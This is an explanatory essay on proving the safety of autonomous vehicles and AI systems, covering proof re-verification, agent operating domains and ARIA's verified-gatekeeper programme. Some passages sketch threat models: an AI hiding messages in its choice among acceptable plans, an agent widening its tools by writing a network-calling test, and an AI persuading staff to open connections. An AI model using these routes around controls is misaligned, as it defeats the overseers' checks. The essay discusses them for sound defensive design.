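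A larger fleet reveals failures sooner. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. A test fleet of 100 vehicles with the same mix of trips would have about one incident every five months, and might need years to reveal the different ways the software fails. But if the vehicles crash 68 per cent less often than human drivers, postponing their use allows some crashes that they would have avoided. This argument against delay is strong for city streets, where Waymo has driven most, and much weaker for freeways until someone shows that the advantage extends to them.

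Critics reply that construction zones were foreseeable. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls them "a daily feature of American freeways" and concludes that the service was not ready for highways. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, had told CBS News in 2025 that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard before they are widely used.

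Some of the people at risk, such as road workers, have not agreed to take part and cannot choose which vehicles approach them. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but they probably don't expect it to speed up in a construction zone. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo did this in May, with police in the distance, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die.

Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of condition. A developer can look for a condition it already knows about. Suppose 20 test vehicles with specialists at the wheel each pass five different closures a night. They would encounter 3,000 in a month, enough to show that the software enters closed lanes at a rate below one in 1,000 if it made no mistakes. A specialist would have to take over before a vehicle entered a closed lane, and engineers would then use simulation to judge what it would have done. That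 is less direct than watching a driverless car, but it doesn't put workers at the same risk. Public service was therefore not the only possible source of evidence about construction zones.

This method can't find conditions nobody thought to look for. A test team that concentrated on cones and signs might never encounter a police traffic break. Some evidence about such conditions will come only from broad driving, and specialists can provide much of it before the first driverless trip. The evidence still missing then is a reason to release vehicles gradually, starting with a few, so that a fault they all share affects only those few.

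A gradual release also needs a rule for when to reverse it. Flight-test teams decide before each flight which measurements will make them stop. A robotaxi company could declare that two entries into closed lanes will end driverless freeway trips until it has found the cause. In May, Waymo stopped the service the day after seven vehicles entered closed lanes. In the autumn, vehicles kept entering closed lanes for almost six weeks before Waymo suspended the service, on the day the DMV imposed its ban.

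## How often must a proof be re-established?

Waymo's June software update did not permanently keep its vehicles out of closed freeway lanes, so a safety claim that engineers have repaired once may need repair again. A proof may also need to be re-established. The mathematics in the example vehicle's braking calculation will still be correct in 20 years, but the vehicle or road it describes may no longer exist.

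### What can change

The engineers have proved that M(c) meets φ for every c in D, and they rely on D lying inside the validity envelope V. Updating the system or revising the world model changes M, and redrawing the domain changes D. Drift in the world moves V without changing anything the engineers have written down.

| What changes | Invented example | What the engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
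| The system | An update adds 0.2 seconds to the delay before braking | Prove the specification for the new system |
| The world model | New tests show that deceleration can be as low as 6 m/s² | Prove the specification in the new model |
| The domain | The operator adds gravel roads | Extend the proof, and show that the model is accurate on gravel |
| The world | The city resurfaces its streets with smoother asphalt | Notice the change, then revise the model or the domain |

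Small changes can add up. With the slower update, the vehicle needs 42.6 metres to stop from 72 km/h. The weaker braking increases that to 47.3 metres, which is still within the 50-metre sensor range. A second update that adds another 0.2 seconds of delay increases it to 51.3 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. Engineers who only checked that each version was nearly as good as the last might approve all three changes.

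Some changes need no new proof. If the operator removes conditions from D, the old proof still holds, because a proof that covers every condition in D also covers any subset of them. The old proof also holds if new tests show that the brakes are always stronger than the model assumes.

Somebody decides to install an update, revise a model or change the operating domain, so a company can make re-verification part of its release process. But the environment can also change without the engineers knowing, such as when a road is resurfaced, because nobody is required to tell them.

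### Checking on a schedule

One way to deal with silent drift is to compare the model with the world at fixed intervals. Suppose the model becomes invalid at random, λ times a year on average, and each re-verification finds and repairs this immediately. The chance that the model is still valid at time t after a check is e^(−λt). Averaging this over an interval of length T gives the share of time the model is valid, so the share of time the system runs on an invalid model is

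1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the model becomes invalid once in two years on average, λ is 0.5.

| Time between checks | Time on an invalid model (%) |
|---|---|
| Two years | 37 |
| One year | 21 |
| Three months | 6 |
| One month | 2 |
| One week | 0.5 |

If changes that invalidate the model occur at rate λ and the interval T between checks is short, the share of time spent on an invalid model is about λT/2, because a change happens on average halfway between two checks. Checking twice as often halves this share. The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ that Dalrymple and colleagues give for n steps also weakens the longer a system relies on one proof.

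Even if the average is 21 per cent, there may be long periods without a valid proof. If a whole fleet uses the same model, the model becomes invalid for every vehicle at once, possibly for most of a year. Engineers could instead require the model to have at least a 95 per cent chance of being valid at any moment. They would then have to check it about every 37 days, which is how long e^(−λt) takes to fall to 0.95.

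The formula optimistically assumes that every check finds the problem. If a monthly check detects an invalid model only one time in ten, the problem lasts about nine and a half months on average. Since the model is valid for an average of 24 months before that, the system spends 9.5 / 33.5, or 28 per cent, of its time on an invalid model, which is worse than with a perfect yearly check. A team that repeats its old braking tests on the same stretch of asphalt every month might do no better.

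The rate λ is also hard to estimate. Suppose a company has found two invalid models in four years, which suggests a rate of 0.5 a year. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year. If the company checks yearly, it could therefore be relying on an invalid model for 3 to 54 per cent of the time. The count omits changes that nobody noticed, so the true rate may be higher still.

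Gradual changes are easier to plan for. Suppose tyre wear reduces the example vehicle's deceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared each year. The deceleration starts at 7, and the proof's conclusion fails below 5, so the engineers have about four years. If the wear could be up to twice as fast, they should measure the braking again within two years. Here the remaining margin is a better guide to when to measure than an average rate of failure.

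### Checking on a trigger, or all the time

Engineers can also re-verify after events such as an update, a collision, a rise in the number of domain exits, or an alarm from a model-compliance monitor. This saves work between events and speeds up the response to them.

Triggers work best when combined with scheduled checks. Suppose monitors immediately detect four out of five changes that make the model invalid, and a yearly check finds the rest. Changes that the monitors miss occur once in ten years on average, so the system spends about 5 per cent of its time on an invalid model, instead of 21 per cent with the yearly check alone. Without the yearly check, the first missed change could leave the model invalid indefinitely. False alarms add work, because each one may start a re-verification that finds nothing.

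Delgrange proposes checking learned models continuously, which would remove the wait for the next scheduled check. The system would keep recalculating the safety margin by which it meets the specification. If the margin fell below a threshold, the system could collect more data, correct the model or reject a risky update. In his warehouse example, a shift in traffic could reduce the margin before any robot hit anything.

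### Reusing a proof after a small update

Frequent re-verification is practical only if it takes little enough computation. Developers often modify a neural network after training, such as by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). Most verifiers then have to verify the modified network from scratch. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, say that precise verification from scratch can't keep up with how often developers modify networks during deployment.

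Much of the work of verifying a network goes into splitting the problem into cases. In many networks, each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on if it is positive. When a verifier considers a whole range of inputs at once, it may be unable to determine which case applies, so it uses an approximation. If the approximation is too loose to prove the property, the verifier treats the two cases separately and splits them further if necessary, producing a tree of subproblems.

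*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses this tree after the network is updated. In the paper's small worked example, the original verification needs nine calculations, one for each subproblem in the tree. The verifier succeeded on the five subproblems at the ends of branches, so it can start with those on the updated network. Removing splits that had helped little reduces these five starting subproblems to three. The verifier still checks every remaining subproblem on the updated network, so an unsuitable tree slows verification but does not lead to a false proof.

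IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times faster for ACAS-XU, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The largest speed-up was 43-fold. Ugare and colleagues also derive limits on how much the weights can change before the tree may have to change too.

FANC, the tool in the 2022 work on proof transfer, saves time by stopping the calculation partway through the network. During the original proof, it finds a template, which is a region of values at an intermediate layer from which the rest of the network always gives an acceptable output. It then adapts the template to the modified network and checks that the output is still always acceptable. If all the values that a range of inputs can produce at that layer fall inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The median speed-up was 1.55 times for quantized networks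 and 1.48 times for pruned ones, with a maximum of 4.1.

Reuse can also make verification slower. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates for many related questions about the same network. Suppose the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and it settles a share ρ of the questions. If creating and checking templates takes a share o of the normal verification time, the speed-up is

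1 / (1 + o − ρ(L − k)/L)

In a seven-layer network with a template at the third layer and an overhead of 10 per cent (an invented figure), verification is 1.3 times faster if the template settles 60 per cent of the questions, but takes about 4 per cent longer if it settles only 10 per cent. Das and colleagues found that the share of questions settled by templates varied widely with the network and how it was trained. A template must be broad to cover many questions, but a broad template may be too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool predicts from a small sample whether templates will help, and was on average 1.13 times faster than an earlier template method.

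An update may also have broken the property, and developers want to find that out quickly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), use the old tree to search first where a violation seems most likely. On 1,445 problems, their tool was clearly faster than IVAN when a violation existed and about as fast when the property held.

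Verifiers can also reuse earlier results when the domain changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records which combinations of neuron states it has found impossible. For the same network, these remain impossible on any subset of the inputs already checked. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on series of related verification problems.

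All these figures are for computing time. Suppose a re-verification takes 90 days, of which 14 are computation and the rest are measurements of brakes and roads. Making the computation 2.4 times faster saves about eight days. If the operating conditions have changed but the network has not, the main task is to measure those conditions again, which none of these methods speeds up.

### Proofs in separate parts

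Engineers can limit how much they must re-prove after an update by dividing the proof into parts with stated requirements. The example vehicle stops within 50 metres on dry asphalt for any delay of up to one second. Once engineers have proved this, they can replace the obstacle detector without redoing the braking proof, as long as each new version keeps the delay within one second and still detects obstacles at 50 metres.

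*Learning to Formulate* (2026) uses this approach to design hardware and software for AI computing, where the design changes at every step. For one matrix multiplication design, reusing earlier proofs cut solver queries at the fifth step from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. A theorem guarantees that a kept proof remains sound, provided that the record of what each part depends on is complete and everything affected by a change is checked again. A complete record is hard to keep outside a computer. The example vehicle's engineers had no record of the road surface, so a change from asphalt to gravel would not have marked any part of the proof for rechecking.

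A more ambitious proposal is for systems to extend their own domains. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, describe a system that detects unforeseen conditions, goes to a safe state and searches an online catalogue for components that could handle them. It tests candidates in a sandbox and installs one if there is enough evidence that it works. The new domain is

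D_new = D_old ∪ D_added

In one example, a network of wireless sensors can send up to 30 packets of data a second, but its owners want 40. The system finds a radio module whose data sheet lists a maximum of 50, tests it and adds it to the network.

Weyns and Andersson call the architecture exploratory and partly speculative. Applying the formula to a safety guarantee also assumes that the new component leaves the old domain intact. A new radio could drain the batteries faster and shorten the time the old guarantee holds, so the system would also have to recheck D_old. When the system reacts to an unforeseen condition, the added domain comes from the component's data sheet. An error in the data sheet could go undetected in the sandbox if the sandbox relies on the same assumptions.

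### Rules that set the rhythm

Regulators have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices settle part of this in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The latest edition of its final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

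A plan for future updates resembles an operating domain, but it covers changes to the system instead of driving conditions. A manufacturer might declare that it will retrain a scan-reading program on new images and release each new version only if it still detects a stated share of tumours. This makes frequent updates practical, but the validation method has to be good enough for versions that do not exist yet.

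Devices that use generative AI are harder to fit into a plan. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists features that can change after release, including the underlying model, the prompts and the guardrails. It also reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA set a deadline of 19 October for comments (FDA, 2026). These ideas are not yet policy, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper is not draft guidance.

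The European Union's AI Act uses a similar trigger for high-risk systems, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count. Certificates from outside assessors also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. At the illustrative rate of one invalid model every two years, a system checked only every four years would spend 57 per cent of its time on an invalid model. The Act therefore also relies on providers to monitor their systems after release.

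A rule that requires a new proof only when the system is modified can miss drift. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the program that reads the images may become less accurate even though the program's manufacturer has changed nothing.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, addresses drift with safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold at which the claim is in doubt. For the example vehicle, the claim could be that the brakes always provide at least 5 metres per second squared, and the threshold could be a single hard stop below 6, so that engineers would investigate while the claim was still true. Such an indicator is more informative about the proof than a crash rate because it directly tests one of the proof's assumptions.

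The UN's Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in service, manage any safety gaps they find and update the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. Such monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it detects them only after an incident, so the proof may have been out of date for some time before the first report.

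### Who should notice?

The developer is well placed to check whether a proof still applies, because it has the vehicles' data and knows what the proof assumes. But it may have to suspend a service if the proof no longer applies, which gives it a reason to dismiss early signs as noise. Its engineers may also repeat their original mistake. For example, engineers who wrote "dry" when they meant "dry asphalt" could check every year that the roads are dry but never check that they are asphalt.

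Regulators don't have the same commercial interest, and can see when several companies' vehicles begin to fail in the same way, but they usually depend on what the companies report. Other organisations may know about a change before any vehicle encounters it. A road authority knows when it will introduce a new type of lane marking, and a tyre maker knows when it changes its rubber. A developer can ask them for notice, so that a change that would otherwise go undetected triggers a re-check of the proof.

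It is probably best for developers to do the measuring, but to agree the indicators and thresholds with a regulator before deployment and report the results whether or not a threshold is crossed. The developer then can't decide after a bad month that the threshold was too strict. Outside engineers should occasionally choose their own tests, since they are more likely to try conditions the developer didn't consider.

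### When the world changes faster than the proof

Re-verification takes time, and the world can change while it is under way. Suppose each one takes a time r and establishes whether the model was valid when it began. The share of time on an invalid model becomes

1 − e^(−λr) (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If r is three months and the engineers start each re-verification as soon as they finish the last, T is also three months. If a change occurs every two years on average, the system spends 17 per cent of its time on an invalid model, compared with 6 per cent if the result were immediate. Several teams could start at different times to shorten T, but the share would never fall below 1 − e^(−λr), or about 12 per cent.

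If conditions change once a month on average, a proof that takes three months has a 5 per cent chance of describing current conditions when it is finished. The problem is worse if other drivers adapt to each new version of the software, because releasing a re-verified version may change conditions again.

Faster proofs reduce r, but engineers can also reduce λ by allowing for more change in the model. The example vehicle needs a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared at 60 km/h, compared with 5 at 72 km/h. If wear reduces the available deceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared a year, the slower vehicle's proof lasts about seven years instead of four, and a resurfaced street is less likely to invalidate it in the meantime.

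## Can general-purpose AI be given an operating domain?

Engineers can write the main limits on the example vehicle as numbers, such as a top speed or a minimum deceleration. A general-purpose AI system is much harder to describe this way. A language model may receive a legal question, a poem and computer code within an hour. A software agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, may take hundreds of actions towards a goal stated in one sentence.

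A car's camera can produce more images than anyone could ever test, but road engineers can ignore most of the differences between them because stopping in time depends on only a few physical quantities. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments also has too many possible inputs to test, with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ that are 1,000 fragments long. The main difficulty, however, is that nobody has found a similarly small set of quantities for text. A program's owner and a thief could send identical requests to find its weak points.

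### Which limits software can enforce

An agent's operating domain could restrict its task, users, tools, permissions, running time and stakes (how much harm a mistake could do). The table shows an invented domain for an agent that fixes bugs in one company's software.

| Attribute | Limit | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A code editor and a test program | The software that runs the agent, which offers no other tools |
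| Permissions | Can change a copy of the code, but not the live product | Account settings |
| Running time | 500 actions | A counter |
| Users | The company's own engineers | A login, which identifies an account but not what the person intends |
| Task | Fixing reported bugs | A human reviewer or a second AI model, both of which make mistakes |
| Stakes | No code that hospitals depend on | Nothing automatic, since someone has to know who uses the code |

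Limits on an AI system's tools, permissions and running time are easier to enforce than most conditions in a road domain, such as rain, because a company can control them directly. For example, it can withhold the password to its live servers.

Even these limits can have gaps. An agent that can write and run tests could write one that contacts a website, which would give it much of what a browser offers unless the company also blocks network access. So the engineers have to consider everything the agent could do by combining its permitted tools.

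A limit on running time can also help bound the risk. If each action has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, 500 actions have at most a 5 per cent chance in total. But the one in 10,000 figure depends on the task and the stakes, which the company can describe but mostly can't enforce. For example, someone could present a new feature, or even a deliberate security hole, as a bug fix.

### What developers do now

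Developers of general-purpose AI rely mainly on testing and restrictions. For example, they may give vetted security researchers answers that the public version of a model refuses to provide, or require a person's approval before an agent spends money.

Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that the safeguards around it would prevent one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. An argument from safeguards depends most directly on the operating domain, so the developer has to revise it whenever the system gets a new tool or a new group of users.

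A developer may have to change its safety argument as its models become more capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore added safeguards instead of relying on the model's inability to help.

These arguments rest on test results and expert judgement, not proof, so a filter that blocked every dangerous request its testers tried may still miss one they didn't think of.

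### A gatekeeper for bounded tasks

A more ambitious proposal is to let a powerful AI system work only on bounded tasks, with a verified gatekeeper between it and the world. David Dalrymple made this the basis of a programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, and described the programme in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the gatekeeper keeps other AI systems within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

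Suppose an AI system schedules a large battery on a power grid (all figures are invented). The battery holds 80 megawatt-hours (MWh) and must always keep 20 in reserve for emergencies. Nearby homes will draw between 10 and 30 MWh in the next hour. The AI system proposes to sell another 25, so in the worst case the battery will hold

80 − 30 − 25 = 25 MWh

after an hour, which is enough. If it proposed to sell 35, the worst case would be 15 MWh and the gatekeeper would reject the plan, even though average demand would still leave 25.

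As in the Simplex architecture, the gatekeeper also has to check that a backup controller could take over afterwards. With 25 MWh left, another hour of high demand would use up the reserve. If the backup can bring in 30 MWh an hour over a power line, it can keep the battery at 25 MWh, so the gatekeeper can approve the first plan. The gatekeeper then repeats the check every hour. The guarantee depends on demand staying below 30 MWh an hour and on the power line working, but not on how the AI system chose its plan.

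A powerful AI system might also send hidden messages through its choice of acceptable plan. If 1,000 schedules are acceptable, each choice can carry about 10 bits of information, which adds up to about 11 kilobytes over a year of hourly schedules. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of the framework's co-authors, suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which would still allow one bit per schedule, or about 1 kilobyte a year in the battery example.

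### Where the programme stands

ARIA's £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools, but later dropped this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

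ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives as one reason that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the gatekeeper proposal, because a gatekeeper restricts only AI systems whose operators choose to use it, and anyone with an equally powerful open model can run it without one.

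Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis (2026) that the original political aim, timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow, "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient by developing open-source tools that let AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and mathematical models. It still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

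ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It also offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security products, which a separate team then attacks using AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These attacks help check the proofs because an attacker can look for conditions that the engineers forgot to state.

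### When a language model writes the world model

Each new task needs its own world model, and writing them all by hand would be impractical. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write them. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to turn written descriptions of situations into formal models. Each formal model had to specify the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of each result, and what each player can observe.

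Nine of the situations were simple games with known rules, for which the researchers had written reference versions. Each language model attempted each game three times, which gave 135 world models. An automatic audit checked that each world model ran and was consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to one. Of the 134 that passed, only 28 exactly matched the structure of their reference versions over the first three moves, ignoring differences in names and order.

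They also scored partial matches. Coverage, c, is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision, p, is the share of the generated structure that the reference justifies. The score combines them:

F1 = 2cp / (c + p)

A model that reproduced the whole reference but padded it to four times its size would score 0.4. The average score was 0.37. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the description had explicitly ruled out, and expanded a compact game to 101 states.

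The language models mostly added structure in the games. In open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, four of the five models mostly left out expected elements. Adding accidents that can't happen only makes the gatekeeper too strict. But if a world model omits a possible accident, or includes a recovery method that doesn't exist, the gatekeeper may approve something dangerous.

For example, suppose a language model writes the battery's world model and gives the power line a capacity of 30 MWh an hour when the real figure is 15. The gatekeeper approves the sale of 25 MWh. After two hours of high demand, the reserve falls to 10 MWh, half the required amount. The world model's code runs and every step of the proof is correct, so neither the audit nor the verifier would reveal the error.

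The other 106 game models were not necessarily wrong, because a situation can be formalised in several reasonable ways and the comparison penalises a model for splitting one state into two. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans. The comparison also covers only three moves, so even a model that matched exactly could contain an error later on.

The inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the researchers made the same request three times, all three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game. In a separate set of situations, adding a country's name often changed the structure of the world model, though the researchers have not yet established whether those changes were unjustified.

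*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects full automation partly for this reason, and argues that AI should assist human experts who can audit the finished model. Human review should help, but a reviewer will probably notice an invented bid more easily than a missing accident.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

The best-known critique of this approach also centres on the difficulty of modelling the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had verified that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but this guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Dickson reports that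 about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Many of the threats people most want to prevent are much harder to model than a landing. Proponents have suggested machines that provably can't synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements of it. Scientists who mapped one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same detail would produce about a million times as much.

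Proponents answer that a proof needs reliable bounds, which are much easier to obtain than exact predictions. The battery's gatekeeper, for instance, doesn't have to predict when anyone will switch on a kettle. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same idea to viruses. Engineers could check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might enter them. This would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback the paper accepts.

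This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one route to harm. Someone could also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, as Dickson had already mentioned. That sequence would not need a protein that opens the cell, so it could pass the check. The engineers would have to add this route to their world model.

The two sides also disagree about how strong the guarantees are supposed to be. Dickson interprets proponents as promising a zero failure rate, and says that an estimated 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be much less interesting. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate and that a safety specification can itself include probabilities of harm. That corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but the value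 of such a guarantee still depends on how low the proved probability of harm is. For a DNA synthesiser, a bound of one in a billion would be very useful, but a bound of 1 per cent would not.

Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over the internet. The defence proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. This could show that a server is running the verified version of a program, but not that the program's world model is accurate.

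Finally, Dickson expects AI to help prove theorems much sooner than it helps model the world. The defence is more optimistic and cites systems that already write simple world models as code. Djaffal and colleagues' results support Dickson, at least when language models work without human help.

### Is a verifiable domain wide enough to be useful?

Proponents agree with much of the argument about scope. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the method isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The paper also excludes many problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The method works best where the science is well understood, as in electricity grids and supply chains. Schwoebel and colleagues describe a similar limit for world models written as code, which suit inventories, markets and schedules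 but not tasks that start from raw images.

Critics doubt that this approach would cover enough useful work. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified tools but argues that such tools could not compete with generally capable AI. A commenter on the defence asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify.

Ammann's thesis targets application areas that could each eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so one application worth £300 million would be about 0.01 per cent of it, and a hundred would be about 1 per cent. That many would easily repay a £59 million programme, but would leave most work to AI systems without such guarantees.

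Proponents answer that the same tools could produce many narrow applications. Different AI systems could share a world model, so people would not have to write a new one for every release. However, people still have to find out what matters in each new field. For example, one team in ARIA's programme is working on pharmaceutical supply chains, where better planning could deliver more drugs on time. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals to help it model the industry and choose applications.

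Narrow guarantees look more valuable when they protect something that many people depend on. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. An earlier American programme set some precedent by producing verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. A proof that a firewall blocks every unauthorised message holds whether the sender is a person or an AI system. The engineers therefore need an operating domain only for the firewall and its hardware, not for the attacker's AI.

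Hatfield-Dodds's objection is convincing if verified applications are meant to replace general-purpose AI, because a company that wants an assistant for all its staff won't accept a battery scheduler instead. The objection is much weaker against verified firewalls and other protective systems, which can be useful however many people use general-purpose AI elsewhere.

But a firewall can't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to authorise a connection. According to the defence, the approach is meant for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology, and the same commenter asked how anyone would write a sound world model of that psychology. Engineers at a power station could make such an attack harder by requiring two people to approve each new connection, but any proof would then have to assume that the AI system can't persuade both.
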